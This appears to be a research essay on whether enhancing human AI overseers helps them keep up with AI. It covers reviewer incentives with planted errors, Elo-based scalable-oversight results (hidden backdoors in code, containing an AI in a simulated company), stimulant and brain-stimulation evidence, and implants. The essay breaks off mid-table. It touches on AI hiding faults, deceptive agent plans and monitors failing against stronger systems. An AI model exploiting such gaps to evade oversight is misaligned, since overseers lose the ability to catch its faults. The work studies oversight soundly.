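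Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Suppose the AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The final output is then correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the employer pays a reward R for each correct output, expected pay rises with effort at the rate R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the rate at which effort raises the chance of catching an error. To keep effort constant as p falls, the employer must therefore raise R in proportion to 1/p. Better payment formulas can slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

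In their simplest example, the chance of catching an error rises in proportion to effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Suppose full effort on one item costs the reviewer the equivalent of $5. To get half effort, the employer has to pay $50 per correct item when the AI errs once in 10 items, $500 when it errs once in 100, and $5,000 when it errs once in 1,000. If enhancement makes checking 20 percent less tiring, these payments fall by 20 percent, but they return to their original level if the AI then makes 20 percent fewer errors.

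Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 5 percent of items contain a planted error and the bonus is $100, the reviewer in the example makes the same half effort for an average of $2.50 an item, however good the AI becomes. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the test. The model assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort. Professional pride surely also motivates them to some degree, although Wharton warns that it won't sustain attention by itself when AI rarely fails.

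A treatment for attention has to improve on what reviewers achieve when their laboratory already gives them breaks, feedback and planted errors. A study that compared treated reviewers with bored colleagues who got none of these would attribute to the treatment gains that better management could produce.

### Knowledge and reasoning

An overseer who reasons well but lacks a fact can look just like one who reasons poorly. METR, for example, measures how long its tasks take people by hiring specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and mostly attended leading universities. METR warns that these specialists probably take longer than a professional who already knew the project would. They lack context, which a briefing or a few months on the project would supply.

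An overseer can know that a result is correct without understanding it. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI in their own work on related fluid equations. Software confirmed that their proof was correct, but the models' explanation in English was barely readable, Scientific American reported, and the two had to work through the steps one by one. An overseer who only had to accept or reject the proof could have relied on the software's check, but one who had to decide what else the method makes possible would also have needed to understand the steps.

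When reasoning does bind, it helps to treat oversight as a contest between the overseer and the AI. The Elo rating, a scale of playing strength devised for chess, turns a difference in ability into a chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here p is the overseer's chance of success and the gap is the AI's rating minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50 percent chance, a gap of 200 points gives 24 percent, and a gap of 400 gives 9 percent. If a treatment added 50 points to the overseer's rating, the chance would rise from 50 to 57 percent against an equal opponent, but only from 9 to 12 percent against one 400 points stronger. Nobody has measured how many points any treatment adds.

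Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied the formula to four games in which one side oversees the other. AI models played the overseers as well as their opponents, so the results may not carry over to people. The researchers then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, the success rates were:

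| Game | What the overseer does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Works out which player is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for hidden faults in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to contain an AI in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the final system is stronger. The differences between games are as striking as the low rates. Under the Elo formula, an overseer would have to gain about 400 points to raise the rate in a single contest from 9.4 to 51.7 percent. The games differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but redesigning the overseer's job may help more than any available improvement in the overseer.

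Engels and colleagues also model how general ability turns into skill at a particular game. Extra ability makes no difference below some minimum, where the player can't play at all, or above some maximum, where the player already makes the best moves. They tested this on a counting game with a known winning strategy, and models stopped improving once they had found it. Enhancement therefore helps only between those two points, and how much it helps varies by game and role. In Debate, more able judges did better while more able debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the side hiding a fault more than the side looking for it, so that kind of oversight gets harder if people and AI both become more capable.

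These findings are limited because the researchers measured general ability with a public ranking of chatbots, which they call imperfect, and because judges with more general ability did hardly any better on one of the four sets of questions used for Debate. The director would learn more by giving reviewers of different ability the same faults to find. If the most able reviewers catch no more than the average ones, a modest gain in reasoning is unlikely to help.

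### How many months a gain would buy

Any gain also has to be weighed against how fast AI improves. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's earlier data, from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

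Suppose an overseer can just keep up with AI at today's time horizon, and a treatment multiplies the length of task the overseer can handle by k. AI catches up when its time horizon has also grown by a factor of k, which takes

months bought = 3.6 × log₂(k)

A gain of 20 percent (k = 1.2) gives overseers about four extra weeks (0.95 months). A gain of 10 percent gives them two weeks, a doubling gives them 3.6 months, and a tenfold gain gives them only a year. At the older doubling time of seven months, a 20 percent gain would give them a little under two months. A treatment that takes a year to test and introduce would need a tenfold effect just to make up for the delay.

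This analogy treats very different things as one quantity. A reviewer who finds 20 percent more faults can't necessarily handle tasks 20 percent longer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, and the same is true of human ability. The time horizon is also the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, a rate far below what most overseers would accept from a system running unattended.

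METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers. Newsroom America reports that models still did worse than people on a test that required judging philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, they wouldn't affect how many months a gain lasts, because the formula uses only the doubling time. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If so, a gain would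 last longer on real work than on METR's tasks.

The largest omission is that checking work can be easier than doing it. If checking always takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, overseers start with a tenfold advantage, worth about a year, but each further gain in their capability adds no more time than before. Gains add more time if checking time grows more slowly than task length. For example, if it grows with the square root of task length, a task four times as long takes only twice as long to check. An overseer who becomes 20 percent more capable can then check tasks 44 percent longer, which adds 1.9 months instead of 0.95. Where faults arise from the way many parts interact, checking time may grow faster than task length, and the same gain then adds less than 0.95 months. The director can find out which case applies by timing reviewers on tasks of one, two, four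 and eight hours, provided they catch the same share of planted faults at each length.

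## Stimulant drugs, caffeine and sleep

A pill is the quickest treatment the director could introduce. Healthy people who want to think better mostly take caffeine or one of three prescription drugs: methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), amphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate and amphetamine mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. All four work within hours, so they avoid the delay that would cancel most of a slower treatment's benefit. But it remains to be shown that they would help the forty reviewers find more faults.

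### How the drugs act and whom they help

Nerve cells release dopamine and noradrenaline to signal to one another, then reabsorb them. Methylphenidate blocks this reabsorption, mainly of dopamine, so more dopamine stays active between the cells. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) explains that amphetamine does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the reabsorption of dopamine only weakly. *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (Battleday and Brem, 2015) lists several other chemicals the drug affects, including orexin and histamine, which help keep people awake. Caffeine instead blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes people sleepy.

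A larger dose isn't always better. Caviola and Faber (2015), in *Pills or Push-Ups?*, describe an inverted U: performance improves as these chemicals rise to an ideal level, then worsens. Suppose, to simplify, that a person scores 100 minus the square of their distance from the ideal. A drug that adds 2 units raises the score of someone 3 units below the ideal from 91 to 99. The same dose lowers the score of someone already at the ideal from 100 to 96. The ideal level also differs between abilities, so a dose that improves memory may impair flexible thinking.

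This would explain why several studies found that stimulants helped people who scored poorly without them but did little for high scorers, or even lowered their scores. Some trials found no link between starting ability and response. But a laboratory presumably hires safety reviewers for their ability, so it should expect them to gain less than the average volunteer.

Sleep loss matters for a similar reason. A tired person has more to regain. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, separate studies of whether a drug improves normal performance from studies of whether it preserves it in bad conditions. Much of modafinil's reputation comes from studies of people who had gone without sleep. Strictly speaking, bringing a tired reviewer back to normal isn't enhancement, but a laboratory that runs night shifts may value it more than enhancement.

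### Small gains in rested people

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest evidence on rested adults. It combines 47 studies that compared a single dose of a prescription stimulant with a placebo. The participants were mostly in their twenties. The table gives the effect sizes.

| Drug | Studies | All tests combined | Abilities with a clear gain |
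|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back a wrong response (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating the contents of working memory (0.28) |
| Amphetamine | 10 | 0.21, but compatible with no effect | None |

Methylphenidate's overall effect is about as large as the one in the earlier example, where a drug helped reviewers find 62 planted faults instead of 60. Strong enhancement would require an effect roughly ten times as large. For monitoring, the most relevant result is methylphenidate's effect on sustained attention, although it comes from only five studies. Modafinil, which people often take to stay focused, did not improve sustained attention in rested participants.

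The true effects may be smaller still. Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked usable figures, and many of those had found no effect. But Battleday and Brem argue in PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* that simple tests may hide a real benefit, because healthy people already do so well on them that there is little room to improve. If they are right, the benefit should be easier to see on harder tasks.

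Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, compared methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine on the same tests, including difficult reasoning puzzles. Forty-eight men took a placebo on one day and a stimulant on another, with 16 men per stimulant. A day after learning 72 words, the methylphenidate group remembered an average of 20.7, compared with 14.1 after the placebo. Caffeine shortened reaction times in an attention test from 403 to 390 milliseconds. Modafinil had no reliable effect on any measure, and none of the three improved logical reasoning. With so few men in each group, the researchers could easily have missed small effects.

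Better recall doesn't guarantee better work either. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. The average score out of 72 was 39.4 for students who took methylphenidate before studying, 40.9 for those who took it before the exam, and 37.8 for those who took only placebos. Chance could easily produce these differences. With about 25 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only large effects, so it makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

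### Chess players who ran out of time

In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) tested stimulants on a task that leaves players plenty of room to improve. Thirty-nine male players took methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine and a placebo on different days. Each day they played twenty 15-minute games against a chess program adjusted to their strength.

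All three stimulants made the chess players think longer, and the players lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, none of the stimulants improved their results. The researchers then excluded the 183 games lost on time. In the remaining 2,876 games, players scored higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the journal that published the trial, reports a gain of about 0.05 points per game, similar to the advantage of always playing white. Mihailov and Savulescu report a gain of 3 to 4 percentage points.

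Excluding the games lost on time may exaggerate the benefit. The drugs caused some of those losses, and players probably ran out of time most often in difficult positions. If so, excluding these games leaves easier games on drug days than on placebo days. The fair comparison for an overseer with a deadline includes every game, and it shows no gain.

Even if the gain is real, it may not carry over to experts. Mihailov and Savulescu point out that the players were amateurs and that the drugs slowed them mainly in the middle of the game. They suggest the drugs merely stopped people from moving too quickly, which coaches already teach beginners to avoid. An experienced reviewer who already takes enough time over a file would gain little from being slowed down.

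### What the chess gain is worth against a stronger opponent

The Elo scale makes it possible to compare a gain of this size with a gap in ability. For a player who starts at 50 percent against an equal opponent and rises to a score of p, the gain in rating is

Elo gain = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A rise from 50 to 57 percent is worth about 49 points. The chess gain is smaller, with a rise to 55 percent worth 35 points and one to 53 percent worth 21.

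As in the earlier Elo example, these points help much less against an opponent rated 400 points higher. An extra 50 points raises the expected score only from 9.1 to 11.8 percent, and an extra 35 raises it to 10.9 percent.

The best human players have ratings a little above 2,800, while the strongest programs have ratings of roughly 3,600 on computer-chess lists. The programs' ratings come mainly from games against one another, so the gap of about 800 points is approximate. With that gap, a person could expect to score about 1.0 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. A drug that added 35 points to the person's rating would raise that score to 1.2, and closing the gap would take about 23 such gains. A stimulant might therefore help when an overseer and an AI system are closely matched, but it can't make up for a large difference in ability.

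### More effort, less method

Bowman and colleagues tested 40 adults aged 18 to 35 on the knapsack problem, which requires a systematic search. A person chooses from items that each have a weight and a value, and tries to pack the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A reviewer deciding which files to inspect in the next hour faces much the same problem. The participants took methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart. In each session they attempted eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

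Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference to that. But they worked harder on methylphenidate, which added about 29 seconds to each attempt, and on amphetamine, which added about 19. Both drugs also led them to move six or seven more items in and out of the knapsack. The increases on modafinil were small enough to be due to chance. On average, participants taking the drugs ended with less valuable knapsacks.

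Each move also achieved less, a drop about as large as making the problem 1.5 levels harder on a scale from 0 to 4 would cause. The first full knapsack people tried shared fewer items with the best one. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people more persistent but less systematic.

The drugs impaired the strongest performers most. People whose moves had been better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on each of the drugs, while weaker performers tended to move above the average. Chance variation between sessions would weaken the correlation between people's placebo and drug results, but it wouldn't normally make it negative. But this was a single trial of 40 people who were new to the task, at doses near the top of the usual clinical range. Experienced reviewers might keep to methods they have practised for years.

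Standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time did not predict who would do better or worse on a drug, and neither did the drug's effect on a person's test scores. So even if a supplier shows the director that a drug improves scores on these tests, reviewers who take it may not search a program any better.

### When the overseer is short of sleep

The evidence is much more favourable for people who have been awake all night. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven trials of caffeine in military personnel who had lost sleep. The effect size was 0.73 for vigilance and speed of response, 0.54 for complex thinking and 0.45 for military tasks. An effect of 0.73 means about 77 percent of people who took caffeine would do better than the average person on placebo.

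These figures are less precise than they look. Several trials contributed more than one result from the same people, and the reports of two trials list the same number of men, average age and dosing times, so both may describe the same group. Some participants had been awake for about 72 hours in harsh conditions. In the trial most like an office night shift, Dutch air force staff who had typically been awake for 17 hours took 300 milligrams of caffeine at midnight.

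Caffeine restores speed more reliably than accuracy. In one trial, it returned the shooting speed of soldiers who had been awake all night to normal but did not make their shooting more precise. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* (Dominik, Waßmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that drinks with caffeine and taurine brought tired surgeons' performance on a simulator back to roughly its rested level without reducing their errors. A tired monitor who has to notice an alarm and stop an agent would benefit from faster responses. A tired person judging whether the agent's plan is deceptive needs accuracy, and should probably leave the decision to a rested colleague.

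Modafinil may do more than caffeine after very long periods without sleep. In *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept 14 men awake for 36 hours twice, once with 400 milligrams of caffeine and once with 400 milligrams of modafinil. Accuracy on a working-memory task was higher after modafinil than before the sleepless night, and about the same after caffeine as before. Because there was no placebo, it is unclear how far performance would have fallen without a drug or how much practice contributed. Dominik and colleagues also cite a study in which modafinil reduced the decline in performance during simulated night shifts. But over longer periods of sleep loss, repeated doses did not stop performance from declining.

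Sleep is the obvious alternative to stimulants. Mihailov and Savulescu cite evidence that naps preserve performance during sleep loss better than modafinil or amphetamine. According to Caviola and Faber, naps of six minutes or more can help some kinds of memory about as much as a night's sleep. They also report that a short bout of exercise moderately improves memory, with some effects lasting up to 48 hours, though exhausting exercise can have the opposite effect. They conclude that the drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training. Few studies have compared these methods directly, so this conclusion relies on comparing results from separate bodies of research. But regular exercise and adequate sleep have no comparable side effects, and a laboratory can make time for both by changing its rota.

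### How a drug programme goes wrong

People on stimulants are poor judges of whether the drugs are working. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (Batistela, Bueno and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which the drug improved participants' sense of wellbeing but not their thinking. Caviola and Faber report that modafinil can make people overconfident in their judgements. Reviewers may therefore tell a director that the pills help when their thinking has not improved.

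Overconfidence is especially harmful in oversight, because reviewers should ask for a second opinion when they are unsure. In an invented example, untreated reviewers find 60 of 100 faults by themselves. They feel unsure about 20 of the 40 they miss and pass those to colleagues, who find half, so the team finds 70. On a drug, reviewers find 62 by themselves but feel unsure about only 12 of the other 38. Their colleagues again find half, which adds 6, so the team's total falls to 68, although a trial that counted only the faults reviewers found by themselves would show an improvement.

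Slower decisions can also cancel a small gain. If the treated reviewers take 10 percent longer on each file, they read about 91 files in the time they used to need for 100. They then make 56 catches of their own instead of 62, fewer than they made without the drug.

Lost sleep makes matters worse the next day. Repantis and colleagues recorded insomnia after single doses of either modafinil or methylphenidate, even though they gave the doses in the early afternoon. Timing is harder for night workers. Some of the soldiers in the trials that Wang and colleagues reviewed chewed gum with 200 milligrams of caffeine at 2, 4 and 6 a.m. If the body removes half the caffeine every five hours, about 300 milligrams, or roughly three cups of coffee, would remain at 9 a.m., when a reviewer coming off shift wants to sleep. A single 200-milligram dose at midnight would leave less than 60 milligrams, but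 it would also help the reviewer less at 5 a.m. The soldiers' total of 600 milligrams is also well above the 400 or so at which caffeine can start to reduce motivation and increase errors, according to Caviola and Faber.

Long-term use can lead to dependence. Roberts and colleagues describe methylphenidate as having a high potential for abuse and modafinil a lower one. Heavy coffee drinkers who stop may get headaches and become tired and less alert, so a reviewer may eventually need caffeine just to reach their original level of alertness. Almost all the trials in healthy people tested one dose or a few, so they can't show whether a benefit would last through months of regular use, or what the harm would be.

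The drugs could also affect reviewers who don't take them. Caviola and Faber suggest that people who overestimate a drug may leave more of the work to colleagues who use it. The director would also be tempted to use the drug in place of staff and assign longer shifts, which would cause the sleep loss the drug was supposed to relieve.

### Where a case remains

The case for prescription stimulants is weak for graders, safety researchers and people who decide on releases. They can usually work rested and during the day, and the measured gains are small under those conditions. Graders also need to work through many items, so slower decisions reduce their output. Safety research depends on original reasoning, and none of these trials showed that a drug improves it. Overconfidence is dangerous in someone deciding whether to release a model.

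Night monitoring is the exception, because stimulants partly correct the sleepiness that makes attention fail at night. The laboratory should first try to avoid the problem by giving the night shift to staff in another time zone, or by having two monitors share it so that each can nap. Caffeine early in the shift is a reasonable next step for people who already tolerate it. Modafinil should be used at most in a rare emergency when no rested replacement is available, under a doctor's supervision and for one night at a time.

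A supplier who wants the director to go further should have to run a trial on real night shifts. One group of monitors would take the drug and another would take caffeine, with the same breaks and naps. The laboratory would plant the same kinds of faults for each group and count the faults caught, the false alarms, the cases referred to a colleague and the files read. It would also record how the monitors slept afterwards and how many faults they caught on the following shift. The trial has to last for months, because a drug that helps on Monday night but disrupts the monitor's sleep on Tuesday could look like a success in a single-dose trial.

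## Brain stimulation and brain implants

Electrical and magnetic stimulation look better suited to shift work than stimulant drugs, because they stop when someone switches off the device, whereas a reviewer can't get rid of a drug at the end of a shift. But stimulation through the skull has given healthy people only small gains, and other researchers often fail to reproduce them. Electrodes inside the brain have done far more for paralysed people, though it is much less clear what they could do for a reviewer who can already speak and type.

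### Currents and magnetic pulses through the skull

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, usually for 10 to 30 minutes. The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire by itself, but it changes how readily they respond to other signals. Researchers hope this helps people learn whatever they are practising at the time. Some use an alternating current or random electrical noise instead.

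Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil on the scalp to produce a focused magnetic field strong enough to make cells near the surface of the brain fire (Riddle, 2026, *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation*). Trains of pulses over days or weeks can produce lasting changes in brain function, and doctors already use them to treat depression.

Monitors need working memory to keep track of an agent's plan. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults did mental exercises with either a real or a sham current. Compared with the sham, the real current had an effect size of 0.19 on working memory overall, 0.42 on tasks that people had practised during the training, and 0.13 on other working-memory tasks. The last result is compatible with no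 effect.

In the earlier example with 100 planted faults, an effect of 0.13 would mean finding 1.3 more of them. Some trials used as many as 20 sessions. At half an hour each, 20 sessions for each of forty reviewers would take up 400 hours of their working time in total.

A supplier could suggest that reviewers practise finding faults during stimulation, so that the task they practise is the job itself. This is sensible, but the figure of 0.42 comes from only nine studies, and its difference from 0.13 could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also assessed 40 sets of trial results for bias and rated only one as low risk.

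Results for sustained attention are mixed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* lists many studies in which tDCS made no difference and several in which it helped. The studies that found no effect might have used the wrong settings, but nobody has identified the right ones. *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects* covers 15 studies of vigilance and finds almost no link between the settings and the results. Performance was slightly better in studies that used more electrodes, but two studies with unusually complex equipment may account for that. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* finds that differences in stimulation explained at most about 4 percent of the variation in results among studies of working memory after a single session.

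The most encouraging evidence concerns memory for events. Such memory depends on the hippocampus, which is too deep for a magnetic coil to reach directly, so researchers stimulate a connected area near the surface. Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network*, combined 38 studies of 1,009 people, some healthy and some with memory problems. The effect size was 0.44 for memory for events and 0.04 for other abilities, including attention, working memory and language. Stimulation before learning helped, but stimulation between learning and the test had almost no effect on average. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event.

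Riddle notes that healthy people benefited about as much as patients did, but that the studies tested memory with computer tasks, so the gain may not carry over to everyday life. A monitor would have less use for better recall, because one who forgets what an agent did an hour ago can search its log. It would be more useful to a safety researcher who has to connect an odd result with one from last month without knowing there is anything to search for.

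*Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) tested stimulation on something closer to reasoning. For five days, 72 healthy young adults learned to solve arithmetic problems, either by applying a procedure or by memorising the answers. A third received random electrical noise over the front of the brain, a third received it further back, and a third received sham stimulation. The frontal group solved the calculation problems about half a second faster than the sham group, but was no better at memorising. The researchers measured the speed of correct answers, so the result doesn't show that people made fewer mistakes.

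The benefit went mainly to participants with weak connections between the brain's frontal and parietal regions, who would normally have learned more slowly. Skilled reviewers may therefore gain less than the average volunteer, as with stimulant drugs.

### Results that other laboratories can't reproduce

*TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity* reports a failed attempt to reproduce an earlier gain. It notes that repeat experiments typically find effects only a quarter to a half as large as the originals, so if a supplier quotes a single study with an effect of 0.4, a repeat would typically find 0.1 to 0.2. Studies of other abilities and other kinds of stimulation have also failed to find gains. *Left Prefrontal tDCS during Learning Does Not Enhance Subsequent Verbal Episodic Memory* reports two double-blind experiments with no improvement in young adults. In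 *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation*, an alternating current made no reliable difference to three tests of working memory. *Lessons learned from an fMRI-guided rTMS study* reports that researchers using newer techniques failed to reproduce an effect of magnetic stimulation on a number task.

Small trials help to explain this record. *Sex Does Matter!* cites a review that found no reliable benefit from single sessions of tDCS, and warns that most studies have too few participants to detect modest effects. Suppose the director gives real stimulation to 20 reviewers and sham stimulation to another 20, and the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations. The trial has only about a 10 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result, and any significant result would exaggerate the benefit, because the measured effect would have to be at least 0.64,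 more than three times the true one. Detecting an effect of 0.2 four times out of five would take about 390 people in each group, or a design in which every reviewer works many shifts with both real and sham stimulation.

### Stimulating memory from inside the brain

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and some of these patients volunteer for memory experiments while the electrodes are in place. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) studied 25 of them. Software learned which patterns of brain activity came before a patient forgot a word, and triggered stimulation only when it detected one. Recall improved by about 15 percent, so someone who remembered 20 words would remember 23. In a smaller trial that year, Hampson, Song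 and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus with patterns modelled on each patient's own activity and reported gains of 35 to 37 percent.

The wrong kind of stimulation can make memory worse. Jacobs, Miller and colleagues tested 49 patients and reported this effect in *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016). All these patients needed electrodes for medical reasons, and epilepsy often damages memory. The trials therefore can't show how much a healthy person would gain, and few healthy people would accept brain surgery for a small improvement in memory.

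### From electrode to sentence

Most brain implants in the news are meant to read the brain, not to improve it. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on what they can do. The team, at the University of California, Davis, worked with a man in his forties who is paralysed and whose speech is almost unintelligible because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). His implant turns attempted speech into text.

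1. He tries to say a sentence. In the area of his brain that controls the muscles of speech, 256 electrodes each measure the voltage 30,000 times a second.
2. Software counts the sudden spikes that indicate firing cells and measures the power of the signal. This reduces the recording to 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network, the decoder, converts these numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English, with an update every 80 milliseconds.
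4. Language models find the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them aloud. He can correct mistakes and rate the result.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through interpreters who had learned to understand him.

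When researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 percent of words right. In daily use, only 53.3 percent of his sentences were completely correct the first time. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, 99 percent accuracy per word would make about 90 percent of sentences that long completely correct, while a rate of 53.3 percent implies roughly 94 percent accuracy per word. In daily life he was often tired, spoke faster and strung several sentences together, and for most of the period he used an older decoder. Anyone who plans to use such a device for oversight should therefore ask for results from ordinary working days, since one wrong word can turn a refusal into an approval.

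He could also move a cursor by imagining hand movements. With small targets, he achieved 2.9 bits of information a second using the implant and 0.8 using an eye tracker. With large targets, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits a second against 1.7, and it needs no surgery.

### Restoring an ability and exceeding a healthy one

The device let this man produce 56 words a minute, more than eight times his previous rate. It would be much slower than speech for a healthy reviewer, who speaks at about 150 words a minute. A supplier can therefore quote an impressive gain for patients that is no evidence of a gain for healthy staff.

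Neuralink's implant is at a similar stage. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and used to control a computer with a stick in his mouth. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull in January 2024 so that a robot could sew fine threads with electrodes into his motor cortex. He can now move a cursor by thinking about it.

In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a pivotal trial for people with ALS. Pivotal trials supply the main evidence for approval. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far and that the implant remains investigational. The announcement didn't give the new trial's size or length.

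Durability may be a smaller obstacle. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* mentions a person with late-stage ALS who used a different implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures.

No trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at any mental task. Researchers have hardly looked, because the risks of brain surgery are much easier to justify for someone who can't speak or move. Even if LINK succeeds, Neuralink would still need separate evidence before it could offer the implant to healthy people. If gathering that evidence took only three years, and AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, those horizons would grow about a thousandfold.

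Implants could still help oversight soon by allowing people with severe paralysis to work as reviewers. The man in the UC Davis trial has already shown that someone in his position can hold a full-time job. This would add skilled people to the staff without making anyone smarter.

### Whether bandwidth holds people back

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks ranging from typing to memory contests and estimated that people work at about 10 bits per second in all of them. This estimate challenges an assumption behind the plan to join people to AI through a fast link, which is that people think much faster than they can speak or type. If they did, a connection with more bandwidth would let them communicate their thoughts faster.

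One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very good typist presses about 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

Estimates for language are somewhat higher. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review the published rates and give about 39 bits per second for speech, across 17 languages, and 28 to 45 for reading. The senses together take in about a billion bits per second. Xie and Alanwar consider such figures accurate only to about an order of magnitude, so the difference between 10 and 39 may mean little. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the speech estimate allows for how well one syllable predicts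 the next but not for everything a listener can guess from the topic.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the 10-bit estimate ignores the rapid control of movement, most of which happens outside awareness. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Jiang gives the example of solving a Rubik's cube, where the estimate includes deciding which face to turn but not positioning the fingers or correcting their grip. The dispute is therefore largely about definitions, and the narrower one, which leaves out control of movement, is more relevant to overseers because a laboratory needs their decisions.

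A more serious gap is that all these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the muscles. Jiang accepts this but doubts that such a stream could be orders of magnitude faster. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their rhythms have kept much the same frequencies, possibly because the brain has to keep time with muscles, whose speed has changed little. This argument makes Jiang's doubt plausible, but only an experiment could settle the question.

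Jiang's most useful contribution is separating three things that people call bandwidth: the signals a device records, the brain states that software can decode from them, and the content that a person confirms as their own. In the UC Davis implant, each of these carries much less information than the one before. Its electrodes take about 7.7 million measurements a second, which software condenses into 25,600 numbers and then into less than one word. Even if all 125,000 words in its vocabulary were equally likely, that would be at most 16 bits per second.

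More electrodes would still help, because recovering even a slow signal from noisy brain activity may take a lot of data. Jiang expects large early gains as devices bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors. The gains should then flatten, because the person still has to form, choose and confirm a thought. A decoder may also pick up a word that the person considered and rejected, or an action that they prepared and then cancelled. For example, it could record an approval when a monitor briefly thought "approve" but decided against it.

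The director would learn more from timing reviewers than from estimating bits. If a reviewer spends 100 seconds reading and judging each file, then 20 seconds typing a 15-word verdict, they finish 30 files an hour.

| How the reviewer gives the verdict | Time for the verdict | Files per hour |
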